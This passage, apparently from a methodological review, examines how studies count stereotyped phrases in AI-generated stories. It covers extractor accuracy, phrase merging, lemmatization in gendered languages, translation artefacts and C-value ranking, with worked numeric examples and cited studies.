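Pan and colleagues checked the steps on 50 randomly chosen stories. The model found about 99% of the relevant characteristics (recall), and 93% of the characteristics it extracted were correct (precision). They judged 97% of the splitting decisions to be correct. In a separate sample of 100 associations, the filter for definitional phrases was correct 98% of the time.

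These figures are excellent, but the researchers made the labels themselves. They had designed the procedure and knew what it was supposed to produce, so they could easily have been generous in doubtful cases. All 50 stories also came from Llama-3.2-3B, so the check provides little evidence about the other two models. Recall is the least trustworthy figure, because measuring it requires someone to search each story for characteristics the extractor missed, and Pan and colleagues describe only judging the ones it had already extracted.

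A larger check, done for *BIASEDTALES-ML*, gave a lower figure. Two annotators reviewed the traits that a smaller extractor, Qwen-3-14B, had identified in 800 stories, 100 in each of eight languages. They found 85.6% of the traits at least partly supported by the story. Their agreement was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.618, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, languages and instructions all differ, and the annotators needed translation tools for some languages. Still, 0.93 on 50 short English stories is probably close to the best case.

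Pan and colleagues ran their extractor at a temperature of 0.7, so it could also return a different list for the same story when run again. An ordinary parser would return the same list each time. Le Jeune and colleagues used three extractors for each story, which protects against errors specific to one model but not against mistakes that all three share.

Stories with two characters also make it hard to decide whom a phrase describes. In Pan and colleagues' results, "collaborates with a Buddhist" is among the strongest associations for Buddhists, and "respects Islamic perspective" is among those for Muslims. The prompts always paired characters of different religions, so these phrases fit the other character much better. Either the extractor assigned them to the wrong character, or the merging step gave a group of phrases a misleading label. At a precision of 0.93, nearly 30,000 stories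 could produce quite a few such errors.

Grammar can help separate the characters. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) uses a dependency parser, a program that links each verb to its subject, to count how often each of two characters is the one who acts. But it analyses only sentences that mention a character by name, so it would skip "She was not a shy girl." For personality, the same study uses a language model to extract descriptors, then ignores any that are not in a fixed list of words for warmth and competence. The predefined list therefore still limits what the study can count, even though the extractor can find descriptors outside it.

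### Splitting too much and merging too much

Even with perfect extraction, someone has to decide when two wordings express the same idea. "Eyes like dark almonds" occurs six times in the stories about group A. Suppose those stories also contain "almond-shaped eyes" nine times, "dark almond eyes" eight times and "eyes the shape of almonds" seven times, and that none of the four phrases occurs in the stories about group B. If they are counted as one phrase, it occurs 30 times for group A and never for group B, a difference that would be hard to overlook. A table with a minimum count of ten would omit all four if they were counted separately.

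Pan and colleagues' results still show some of this scattering after the merging step. Their list for men under the neutral prompt has separate entries for "supportive", "supports others", "supports a friend" and "supportive of a teammate". The list for women separates "nervous", "anxious" and "experienced anxiety". Their own check also showed mild scattering, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 for completeness, which measures how far equivalent phrases ended up together.

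Homogeneity, which measures whether each merged group contains only equivalent phrases, was a perfect 1. It may be lower on the full set, because the number of pairs that could merge by mistake grows roughly with the square of the number of different phrases, and 50 stories contain far fewer such pairs. Pan and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.63 because it gave balanced scores on these same measures. If they chose it using the same 50 stories, the scores overstate how well the merging works.

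A threshold that is too loose can hide the difference a researcher is looking for. Suppose "big brown eyes" occurs 100 times for group A and 110 times for group B, and the program merges it with the almond phrases, which occur 30 times for group A and never for group B. The merged counts are 130 and 110, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. If the randomly chosen label is "big brown eyes", readers of the table won't know that the count includes the almond phrases.

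Small modifiers are especially easy to lose. If a model describes one group's lawyers as "articulate" and another's as "surprisingly articulate", the bias is entirely in the adverb. A program that trims unnecessary detail or merges phrases with similar meanings may well count both as "articulate" and report no difference.

Splitting phrases can also create a false pattern. Pan and colleagues found "quiet", "silent" and "waiting quietly" among the strongest associations for Asian characters in stories by Qwen3-8B. If a program split "quietly determined" into "quiet" and "determined", each Asian character described that way would add to the evidence that the model writes Asian characters as quiet, even though the phrase mostly conveys strength of will.

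No similarity threshold avoids both wrongly merging and wrongly separating phrases, because embeddings measure general similarity of meaning and don't capture which distinctions matter for a given group. Researchers can store the original wording beside each merged label and count both. If the label "articulate" is equally common for two groups, they can quickly check the original phrases to see whether one group is more often called "surprisingly articulate".

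## Inflection, grammatical gender and translation

In languages other than English, one description can have several spellings even when a model uses the same words. English adjectives don't change to match their nouns, and most English nouns have only a singular and a plural. In Spanish, adjective endings depend on number and grammatical gender. In Russian, they also depend on case, which shows a noun's role in the sentence. A program that compares strings of letters counts each spelling as a separate phrase.

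Suppose the model had written the invented corpus in Russian and used "rich cultural heritage" 120 times for group A, exactly as often as in English. The count might divide like this:

| Russian form | Case | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| "bogatoe kulturnoe nasledie" | nominative or accusative | 46 |
| "bogatogo kulturnogo naslediya" | genitive | 34 |
| "bogatym kulturnym naslediem" | instrumental | 22 |
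| "bogatomu kulturnomu naslediyu" | dative | 10 |
| "bogatom kulturnom nasledii" | prepositional | 8 |

A list of every phrase with at least 50 occurrences would include the English phrase but none of the five Russian ones, even though the model describes group A the same way in both languages.

Some phrases lose much more of their count than others. The Russian for "with a warm smile" is "s tyoploy ulybkoy", and its endings stay the same wherever it occurs, because the word for "with" requires one particular case. If most of the 300 warm smiles come in that expression, the phrase keeps most of its count. Ranking phrases by frequency in unprocessed Russian text therefore favours set expressions over descriptions that can occur anywhere in a sentence.

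### Reducing words to their dictionary forms

The usual remedy is lemmatization, which replaces each word with its lemma, the dictionary form that represents all its inflected forms. A lemmatizer typically labels each word's class and grammatical features first, then looks up or predicts the lemma. For Spanish adjectives, the lemma is the masculine singular. In an example from *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), "la llave bonita" ("the pretty key") becomes "el llave bonito". This is ungrammatical because "llave" is feminine, but it still works as a label for counting.

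Lemmatization changes fairly little in English. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes using it before listing the words most characteristic of texts for women and for men. There it would merge "stands" with "stood". In a language with grammatical gender, lemmatization can determine whether the analysis finds any difference between groups.

Suppose a model writes 500 Spanish stories about women and 500 about men. It calls the women "muy trabajadora" ("very hardworking") 90 times and the men "muy trabajador" 90 times.

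| Phrase | Stories about women | Stories about men |
|---|---|---|
| "muy trabajadora", as written | 90 | 0 |
| "muy trabajador", as written | 0 | 90 |
| "muy trabajador", after lemmatization | 90 | 90 |

Lemmatization merges these into one phrase, which the model uses equally often for both genders. Without it, they look like two of the most gendered phrases in the corpus.

The error can also hide a real difference. If the model called men hardworking only 45 times, "muy trabajador" would still appear only in stories about men and look like a male phrase, even though the model called women hardworking twice as often. "Muy inteligente" has the same form for both genders, so its counts would be correct, and a researcher who checked only that phrase might not suspect a problem.

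*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) lemmatized the adjectives in its corpora from six languages because its tests would otherwise simply detect agreement. A related distortion can affect programs that merge phrases by embedding, as Pan and colleagues' does. For example, two Spanish adjectives could look similar partly because both are feminine. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammatical gender caused large artefacts in embeddings of single words and that lemmatization reduced them. Newer embeddings of whole phrases may be less affected.

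### When the lemmatizer is wrong

A lemmatizer can also give the masculine and feminine forms of a word different lemmas. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) describes this problem in some very common Italian words, which the researchers fixed by pairing the forms by hand. Other words have two possible lemmas. The Italian "usato" ("used") can be a form of the verb "usare" or a separate adjective, and the researchers picked one of the two lemmas at random for each occurrence. This suited their goal of removing traces of gender, but it would be a poor choice for a phrase count because it would split a phrase with 100 occurrences into two entries with about 50 each.

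Standard software may not identify lemmas accurately enough, even for a major language. *Le sens de la famille* (2024), a study of French words for relatives, kept its software's grammatical labels but replaced many of the lemmas with entries from a dictionary of inflected forms. The study of inanimate nouns took the easier precaution of dropping rare lemmas, many of which are mistakes. A phrase counter that did the same might also lose "eyes like dark almonds", which occurs only six times.

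Researchers can also match masculine and feminine forms by spelling alone. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, built a test of gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages, 20 of which show gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs. They attributed each English sentence to a man and to a woman ("The man said…", "The woman said…") and translated both versions with Google Translate. They treated identical translations as neutral, treated translations that differed by no more than two letters in a single word as a gendered pair, and discarded the rest.

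"Trabajador" and "trabajadora" would pass that test. French pairs such as "directeur" and "directrice" would fail because they differ by too many letters, even though *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) lists "-teur" and "-trice" among the language's regular patterns. The test discarded the most sentences in Slavic languages, probably because several words in a sentence often change together. Professional translators agreed with 94.5% of the resulting gender labels in the gendered languages.

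Rowe and colleagues deliberately made the rule strict, preferring to lose good pairs rather than keep bad ones. In phrase counting, a strict rule has a different drawback, because a pair that the program fails to recognize stays in the results table as two phrases, each apparently exclusive to one gender.

### What the dictionary form leaves out

Some endings, such as Spanish diminutives, carry the kind of meaning that a study of bias is meant to detect. "Viejecita" means roughly "little old lady" and can be affectionate or condescending. A lemmatizer that reduces it to "viejo" ("old") would hide a model's tendency to call old women "viejecitas" and old men simply "viejos".

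Feminine forms can differ from masculine ones in more than gender. A French text can call a woman "une poète" or "une poétesse", and some readers find the second form belittling. Converting both to "poète" would hide which one a model uses more often to describe women. In Spanish, "muy zorro" is a backhanded compliment that calls a man crafty, while "muy zorra" is a sexual insult, so merging them would count two very different descriptions as the same phrase.

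Grammatical number can also change whether a phrase describes a group or a person. "Mujeres trabajadoras" may be a general statement about women, whereas "mujer trabajadora" usually describes one person. Since stereotypes are about groups, a researcher may well want to count plural forms separately.

Turkish verbs are a more serious problem, because the negative is a suffix. "Korktu" means "was afraid" and "korkmadı" means "was not afraid", but both have the lemma "korkmak", "to fear". Lemmatization would repeat the mistake of counting "shy girl" in a sentence about a girl who isn't shy, unless the program stores the negation separately.

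Endings can also help show whom a phrase describes. In a Spanish story about a brother and sister, "muy trabajadora" probably refers to the sister. The clue isn't fully reliable, because adjectives agree with nouns, not people. A man can be described as "una persona muy trabajadora" because "persona" is feminine. It is still better to assign descriptions to characters before lemmatizing, and to keep the original wording beside the lemma.

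### What counts as a word

Languages also differ in what they write as one word. The German for "cultural heritage" is "Kulturerbe", and "almond eyes" is "Mandelaugen". A program that keeps only sequences of two or more words would count the English phrases and skip the German ones, unless they were part of a longer phrase such as "reiches Kulturerbe" ("rich cultural heritage"). Software can split compounds, but it needs a rule for whether to treat "Hausfrau" ("housewife") as one idea or two. Ranking phrases by word count is also unreliable across languages, because "rich cultural heritage" has three words in English and two in German.

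In languages with many suffixes, a single word can express a whole clause. The Turkish "çalışkandı" means "he or she was hardworking". Lemmatization reduces it to "çalışkan" ("hardworking"), so its different forms are counted together, but a phrase counter would still ignore it because it is a single word. For such languages, it makes more sense to count descriptions of any length than to require two words.

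Chinese has no case or gender endings to split a phrase's count across several forms, but it is written without spaces, so software has to decide where words begin and end. It could divide "fengfu de wenhua yichan" ("rich cultural heritage") into four words, or into three by treating "wenhua yichan" ("cultural heritage") as one word instead of a two-word phrase. A study that used different software for two sets of stories could therefore find a difference that came only from how the text was divided. A test based on characters, such as Gerdjikov and Schulz's, doesn't require dividing the text into words.

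### Agreement in the prompt

Grammatical gender complicates the prompts too. It is easy to replace one group with another in an English template, but in other languages the same replacement often produces bad grammar. Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *SHADES* while compiling more than 300 stereotypes in 16 languages with 43 native and fluent speakers. In their French example, "Les femmes sont gentilles" ("Women are nice"), replacing "femmes" with "hommes" ("men") also requires changing "gentilles" to "gentils".

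The speakers first wrote the contrasting sentences by hand. Contributors who were comfortable with linguistic analysis then made templates with labelled slots, so that a slot marked masculine accepts only masculine expressions and one marked plural accepts only plurals. Without these labels, half the prompts in a comparison could be ungrammatical, and the errors might cause a difference in the model's output.

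A grammatical translation of a prompt can still contain more information than the English original. "A story about a Norwegian" leaves the person's sex open, but the Spanish version has to use "un noruego" or "una noruega". If a researcher always chooses the masculine, a comparison between nationalities becomes mostly a comparison between men. Models also default to the masculine in many languages. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to masculine forms being more common in training data and often needing fewer tokens.

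These problems were awkward for tests designed around English, as an earlier study shows. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one test, a model picked ten words from a list to describe a man or woman with a given occupation. The French and Spanish lists included both forms of each adjective, which made them longer than the others. The study reported results by category of word, such as "communal", so splitting an adjective into two forms did little harm as long as both were in the same category.

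Another test asked the model to fill in "he" or "she" before a phrase such as "is the most empathetic person I have ever seen". Zhao and colleagues excluded French and Spanish from this test because adjectives are gendered in those languages. However, a direct Spanish translation would use "la persona más trabajadora" for both men and women, so the feminine ending would give a misleading hint in every prompt instead of revealing the answer.

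### Adjectives in stories for boys and girls

The largest comparison of story descriptions in languages with and without grammatical gender comes from *BIASEDTALES-ML*, published in April 2026. Three open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, wrote its 349,920 bedtime stories in eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Each language had 2,916 prompts, which combined 27 nationalities, six religious backgrounds (including atheist), two social classes, three descriptions of the parent and three of the child (boy, girl or neutral). Each model answered every prompt five times. Native speakers adapted the prompts to each language, and the models wrote directly in that language.

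The extractor then listed adjectives for the main character, and the researchers compared the adjectives in stories for boys with those in stories for girls. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If P and Q are the two distributions of adjectives and M is their average, the divergence is

½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D sums, over all adjectives, each one's share multiplied by the logarithm of its share divided by its share in M. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no adjective in common.

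Stories by Llama-3.1-8B had a higher median divergence in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Qwen-3-8B, the two sets of languages were about the same. (Swahili was in neither set.)

Gender agreement could produce a large divergence without any difference in meaning. Suppose a model describes boys and girls identically in Spanish, and half of its adjectives, such as "curioso" and "curiosa", change with gender while the other half, such as "valiente" ("brave"), don't. The divergence is 0.5 if the program counts the forms as written, but 0 if it lemmatizes them first. *BIASEDTALES-ML* doesn't mention merging gendered forms in its description of the extraction step, so some of Llama's higher divergence may come from gender agreement.

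But Qwen also wrote in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, and the same extractor processed its stories, so if agreement were the whole explanation, Qwen should show the gap too. The researchers suggest that Qwen is less sensitive to grammatical gender, perhaps because of its training objectives and data, though they didn't test this. The difference could also come from the choice of hero because, as in *Once Upon a Bias*, the prompt specifies only the listener. If Llama usually matched the hero's gender to the child's, and Qwen more often wrote about a boy or an animal regardless of the child, agreement would separate the adjectives mainly in Llama's stories. Qwen might also prefer adjectives that don't change with gender. The stories are public, so anyone could lemmatize the adjectives and repeat the calculation to see how much of Llama's gap remains.

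The contrast also compares only three languages with four, and they differ in many ways besides grammatical gender. The study's most useful result may be that, for some models, gender associations in English are a poor guide to those in other languages. The researchers scored each model's gender associations across several kinds of description. Llama-3.1-8B's English scores had low or negative similarity to its scores in several other languages, while Qwen's scores were similar across most pairs of languages.

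Results for Swahili need particular caution. Language-identification software recognized only 31.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's intended Swahili stories as Swahili, compared with at least 99.8% of its stories in every other language. The researchers excluded the rest, so the stories they kept may not be typical of what the model writes when asked for a Swahili story.

### Translating before counting

Counting phrases in the original languages requires a lemmatizer and a competent reader for each language. Translating everything into English first is much simpler, since one program can process all the texts and one person can read the results. However, the counts then reflect the translator's word choices as well as the model's.

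Translators merge synonyms, which can hide bias. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) summarizes earlier evidence that machine translation favours common words and forms and reduces the variety of vocabulary. Spanish has another word for a hardworking woman, "hacendosa", which means diligent about housework. Suppose a model uses it 40 times for women and never for men, in addition to the 90 uses of "trabajadora" and 90 of "trabajador". A translator could easily turn all of them into "hardworking", giving 130 uses for women and 90 for men. The counts would then show only a mild difference in a compliment, and the most stereotyped word in the corpus would be lost.

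Translators also add gender. Finnish, Turkish and Persian have one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English often has to choose. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested this with 3,950 short examples from six such languages. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. One Finnish example says that the king is a Muslim and the queen is a Christian, then that "hän" (he or she) is helpful and kind. The translator's choice of pronoun determines whether the Muslim or the Christian is described as helpful and kind, and a count of phrases by religion would reflect that choice.

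Zahraei and Emami designed many of the sentences to be ambiguous, and they tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Ordinary stories usually contain more clues about gender, and newer models may use them better. Still, more recent work on translation in other directions also finds a masculine default. *ConGA* (2026) reports it for English sentences with no clue about gender, and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports it for names of occupations translated from Basque into gendered languages. Machine-translating English prompts can therefore introduce bias, because "a doctor" may become a male doctor in the prompt itself. Translation into English routinely removes gender. For example, the Spanish "trabajadora" becomes "hardworking", which no longer shows that the person is a woman.

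Overly literal translation can also cause errors. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) gives "gain more quality of life" as an example of an awkward translation by a language model. A researcher could mistake a phrase like this, introduced by the translator, for one that is distinctive of a group. Even an accurate translation can change how offensive a phrase seems. "Ojos rasgados", a common Spanish description of East Asian eyes, could become "almond-shaped eyes", which many readers find exoticizing, or "slanted eyes", which is widely considered insulting, so a researcher judging harm from the English list would be judging the translator's choice.

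Specialists call the typical features of translated text "translationese". According to *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), language models produce more varied translations than specialized systems do, but their output is still clearly distinguishable from human-written text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that simple classifiers can identify the source language of a translated text. So if English translations of Hindi and Tamil stories contain different phrases, some of the difference may come from translating Hindi and Tamil rather than from the content of the stories.

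Stories are probably among the harder texts to translate. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) compared translations by open models with human ones using BLEU, which scores overlap with the human wording from 0 to 100. The models averaged 39.5 for legal texts, 26.7 for medical texts and 12.4 for literature. Good literary translators vary their wording more, which lowers the score even when a translation has no errors, and the researchers didn't adjust for the difficulty of different language pairs. They also looked for added names and places, and for words from lists of bias-related terms that appeared in only one of the two translations. Their program flagged 798 cases of possible cultural bias and 265 of possible gender bias.

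### Ten South Asian languages, by way of English

In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) used translation to compare ten South Asian languages. Purdah is a set of practices that restrict women's visibility, for example through clothing. The researchers had the open model mT0-xxl write stories, to-do lists, and descriptions of hobbies and values for 48 identities, each combining a religion (Hindu or Muslim), a gender, a marital status and a number of children. The model produced 70 texts per identity, task and language, for a total of 100,800 before filtering.

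A second model, IndicTrans2, translated the texts into English. The researchers then lemmatized the translations and searched them for terms from a lexicon of marriage, gender, religious and family stereotypes. They started the lexicon with 301 terms from published research, added synonyms by hand to reach 342, and used software to expand it to 923. A term's score was its share of the words written for an identity and task, multiplied by a weight that was larger for terms that occurred with fewer identities and tasks. The bias score was the sum of the scores of all matching terms.

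To-do lists showed the widest gender gap. In the six Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, the average score was 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men. "Housewife", "clean" and "chore" were among the women's top terms. Hindu identities scored higher than Muslim ones (0.202 versus 0.153), the reverse of earlier results from English. Across all identities, to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages averaged 0.177, compared with 0.125 in the four Dravidian languages, which include Tamil and Telugu.

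The gender result is the most convincing of these. Texts about women and men in the same language went through the same translator, so translation errors alone seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The lexicon may explain some of it, since it has 230 to 350 terms for each female identity and 130 to 230 for each male one. A high score doesn't necessarily mean negative language, because the lexicon includes positive terms such as "love" and "happy", which partly account for the score of married Hindu men.

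The difference between the language families is less certain. Rinki and colleagues connect it to purdah being more common where people speak Indo-Aryan languages, but IndicTrans2 could be more likely to produce words from the lexicon when translating those languages. If it translated a Hindi word as "housewife" and a Tamil word with the same meaning as "homemaker", the scores would depend on whether the lexicon contained both. The researchers also removed a larger share of the Dravidian texts (about 8%) than of the Indo-Aryan texts (about 5%) when they filtered out duplicates and failed translations.

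They checked 10 to 20 translations per language and acknowledge this as a limitation. Even if all 20 translations in a sample had no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With ten error-free translations, the limit is 26%.

The lexicon also brings back the weakness of any predefined list, which can miss stereotypes it wasn't built to cover. One translated Telugu text says that a childless Muslim man is expected to have few interests or passions. The research behind the lexicon associated childlessness with stereotypes of women, so the list had no corresponding terms for men. Rinki and colleagues still found and discuss the sentence, and they have published the top words for each identity, including words outside the lexicon.

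### Stories from 92 languages

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, relied on translation even more heavily. They wrote five story premises about imaginary cultures, such as a tribe that records its history in scents, and used Google's translation service to put them into 92 languages. Four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families outlined a story from each premise in each language, for a total of 1,840 stories, only one for each combination of model, premise and language. The researchers then used the same service to translate the stories back into English and compared their embeddings.

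For three of the four models, stories from southern African languages formed a fairly tight cluster close to English. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models "thinking" in those languages much as they do in English. Stories from GPT-4o-mini showed no clear regional clusters.

According to a footnote, translation can't make the comparison unfair, because every story went through the same translator and the same embedding model. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons between models, since four stories in Zulu are all subject to the same difficulties. It doesn't work for comparisons between languages, because the same software can be excellent for French and much worse for Zulu, and a weaker translator may well produce plainer, more uniform English. The same software also translated the premises, so the models may have received clumsier instructions in some languages than in others.

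The limit of 500 tokens per story may also have contributed. Models often need more tokens per word in languages that are rare in their training data, so stories in those languages could have stopped earlier and stayed closer to the premise, which was originally in English.

Leaving texts untranslated doesn't help if the measuring tool works mainly in English. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared 54 AI-generated stories with traditional Indian texts. Stories prompted in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali scored as less faithful to the tradition than stories prompted in English. For a Rajasthani epic, average similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47. But the traditional texts were in English translation, so part of the drop may come from comparing texts in different languages.

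### Checking a translated count

The most direct check is to have bilingual readers compare the translations with the originals. A random sample of translations may contain none of the top phrases, so it is more useful to take each phrase that supports a claim, draw perhaps 20 of its occurrences for each group and read the original sentences. Readers should also mark the descriptions in some of the originals and check which are missing from the English, because starting from the English phrases will not reveal that a word such as "hacendosa" was dropped.

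As a second check, the researcher can lemmatize and count both the original texts and their translations, then compare the gaps between groups. In the Spanish example, the original shows an even count for "trabajador" and a gap of 40 to 0 for "hacendosa", while the English shows 130 to 90 for "hardworking". A person needs to read the phrases whose gaps differ between the two counts. If a gap is about the same size in both, translation probably didn't create it. Using native-speaker prompts, as Le Jeune and colleagues did in their ten languages, removes another possible source of differences.

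Researchers can use a control text to measure the translator's contribution separately. For example, they could take 200 Turkish stories about women and make a second set by replacing the names with men's names and changing the few words that reveal gender, such as "girl". Both sets would contain the same descriptions, so if "strong" appeared 80 times in the English translations about men and 60 times in those about women, the translator would have added the difference.

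A similar test would suit the 92-language study. The researchers could take stories that human translators have already put into dozens of languages and run those versions through the same service into English. If the versions from southern African languages clustered near English again, there would be no need to explain the cluster in the AI-generated stories by how models work.

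## Ranking phrases by length and number of occurrences

After a program has extracted the phrases, merged their inflected forms and counted them, the researcher has to choose how to rank them. The ranking determines which phrases appear in a published table, which rarely has room for more than ten or twenty per group.

### Three rankings of the same five phrases

The simplest order is by occurrence count. Another option is to put the longest phrases first and use the count only to break ties. The C-value combines length and count in a single score. Frantzi, Ananiadou and Mima (2000), in *Automatic recognition of multi-word terms*, introduced it as a way of finding technical terms. These are the results for group A in the invented corpus:

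| Phrase | Words | Occurrences | Rank by count | Rank by length | C-value | Rank by C-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm smile" | 2 | 300 | 1 | 4 | 300 | 1 |
| "cultural heritage" | 2 | 150 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| "rich cultural heritage" | 3 | 120 | 3 | 3 | 190 | 2 |
| "walks down to the river" | 5 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 93 | 3 |
| "eyes like dark almonds" | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

Sorting by count favours short phrases and puts the uninformative "warm smile" first.

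Sorting by length puts the phrase from the one story that got stuck in a loop first. "Eyes like dark almonds" comes second, but only because the table has five rows. In a complete list, every five-word phrase would rank above it, including those that occur once. Under the n-gram rule there could be thousands of these, since a 12-word sentence contains eight five-word runs.

The loop would also take up more than one row. If the repeated sentence is "She walks down to the river" and the program ignores full stops, the story contains six different five-word runs, such as "to the river she walks", each occurring 39 or 40 times. All six would probably be near the top of the list.

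### How the C-value works

The formula for the C-value is:

C-value = log₂(number of words) × (occurrence count − mean count of the longer phrases that contain it)

The program subtracts nothing for a phrase that isn't contained in a longer phrase on the list. "Warm smile" therefore scores 1 × 300 = 300, and "rich cultural heritage" scores 1.585 × 120 = 190.

The logarithm gives longer phrases a mild advantage. It is 1 for two words, 2 for four words and 4 for 16 words, so a 16-word phrase gets four times the weight of a two-word phrase, rather than eight times as it would if weighted by length. For a single word it is 0, so the score can't rank single words.

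The subtraction deals with nested phrases. "Cultural heritage" occurs 150 times, but 120 of those are inside "rich cultural heritage", which leaves 30.

Nested phrases also appear near the top of real lists. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) lists the most frequent four-word sequences in a large collection of AI-generated Czech. Two of the top ten are "jaký je váš názor" ("what is your opinion"), with 994 occurrences, and "je váš názor na" ("is your opinion on"), with 990. The counts are so close that both phrases are almost certainly parts of the five-word question "jaký je váš názor na". If all 990 occurrences of the second phrase come from that question, the C-value would be about 2,299 for the whole question, 8 for the first phrase and 0 for the second.

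Because the score subtracts the mean rather than the total, it can rise when more of a phrase's occurrences are inside longer phrases. Suppose 20 of the remaining 30 occurrences of "cultural heritage" are in "proud cultural heritage". The mean of 120 and 20 is 70, so the score rises from 30 to 80, even though only ten occurrences are now outside a longer phrase. The reasoning is that a phrase that combines with several different words is probably a unit in its own right. That makes some sense for bias too, since a model that writes about both rich and proud cultural heritage repeats the idea of heritage more than either adjective.

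The score also depends on the segmentation rule. If 80 of the 120 occurrences of "rich cultural heritage" follow the word "a", and the program accepts "a rich cultural heritage" as a phrase, the longer phrase scores 2 × 80 = 160. The score for "rich cultural heritage" drops from 190 to 1.585 × 40 = 63. The added "a" changes the ranking but not the meaning. Filtering out phrases that begin with an article would fix this case.

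The C-value helps remove duplicates from a list, but it doesn't measure bias. It still ranks "warm smile" first and "eyes like dark almonds" last, and it now ranks the loop above "cultural heritage".

### Why long phrases have small counts

A phrase can never occur more often than a shorter phrase inside it, and each additional word gives the model another chance to write something else.

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, provides figures that show how quickly repetition disappears. The study compared about eight million words by various language models with about eight million words by people, and counted the different n-grams in each collection. Dividing the total number of n-grams by the number of different ones gives the average number of occurrences:

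| Length | Model text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 173 | 65 |
| 2 words | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 words | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 words | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Most four-word runs in either collection occur only once, but 31% of the runs in the model text repeat an earlier one, compared with 11% in the human text. "One of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. The prompts may explain some of this gap, because texts that answer the same prompt tend to share phrases, and Massaro chose the human texts at random instead of matching them by topic.

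The gap in frequency between the most common phrases and the rest is also larger in model text. By Massaro's fitted lines, the count of a four-word sequence falls by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold step down the ranking (from 10th to 100th, for example), compared with about 1.5 in human text. Massaro expected lemmatization to widen this difference, but it had almost no effect in English, where lemmatization changes little anyway.

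Long phrases rarely recur, so one with a high count usually has a specific cause. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* (Williams, Lessard and colleagues, 2014) gives the second most common five-word phrase in each of four large collections. In the *New York Times* it is "because of an editing error", in English Wikipedia "the average household size was", on Twitter "i uploaded a youtube video" and in song lyrics "na na na na na". All four are routine formulas that make their source easy to recognize. In AI-generated stories, a long frequent phrase could come from a formula of the genre, a sentence copied from the prompt or the model repeating itself in a loop. It could also be a stereotype that the model always words the same way, but a researcher has to rule out the other explanations first.

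Williams and colleagues object to ranking n-grams of different lengths together, because the runs overlap and count the same word several times. Their alternative is to cut each clause into phrases at random, with a 50% chance of a cut between any two words, and calculate how often each phrase would result. In the middle of a clause, "warm smile" comes out whole one time in eight, since it needs a cut on each side and none inside. The chance halves with every further word. If all five phrases from the invented corpus were in mid-clause, their expected frequencies would be:

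| Phrase | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| "warm smile" | 37.5 |
| "cultural heritage" | 18.8 |
| "rich cultural heritage" | 7.5 |
| "walks down to the river" | 0.6 |
| "eyes like dark almonds" | 0.2 |

This is the same order as the raw counts. The method solves the double counting, but it makes long phrases even harder to notice.

Software that finds a document's key phrases weights length in still other ways. *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* (Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas, 2019) describes one method that gives single words a length factor of 1 and longer phrases a factor of 2, and another that adds up the scores of a phrase's words, which favours long phrases. No weighting is obviously correct for a study of stereotypes, so it is worth checking whether a phrase that supports a claim stays near the top under more than one.

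### Stock phrases at the top of the list

The top-ranked phrases in a raw list mostly reflect the model's general habits. Milička and colleagues measured some of these habits by giving models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts from a 2021 collection and asking for a continuation, so the human and AI-generated texts start from the same topics and styles. Thirteen models from five companies produced about 27 million tokens of English, a collection called AI Brown. The researchers built a second collection, AI Koditex, in the same way from 676 Czech texts.

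"A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in the British originals. The originals contain only about a million words, so the phrase's true rate in that kind of writing could be up to about three per million. Even then, the models would use it more than 50 times as often as people do. At 163 per million, the phrase would occur about 80 times in 500 stories of 1,000 words each, and would rank fourth in the invented corpus, ahead of the loop.

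The phrase is rare or absent in base models, which are trained only to continue text, but common in several companies' models that were trained further to follow instructions. Milička and colleagues suggest that the phrase spreads because companies train on text from one another's models.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) looked for overused phrases in fiction. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit, removed common words such as "the" and "against", and divided the frequency of each remaining word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. For Google's gemma-3-12b, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara", 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", 731 for "voice trembling slightly" and 550 for "felt profound sense".

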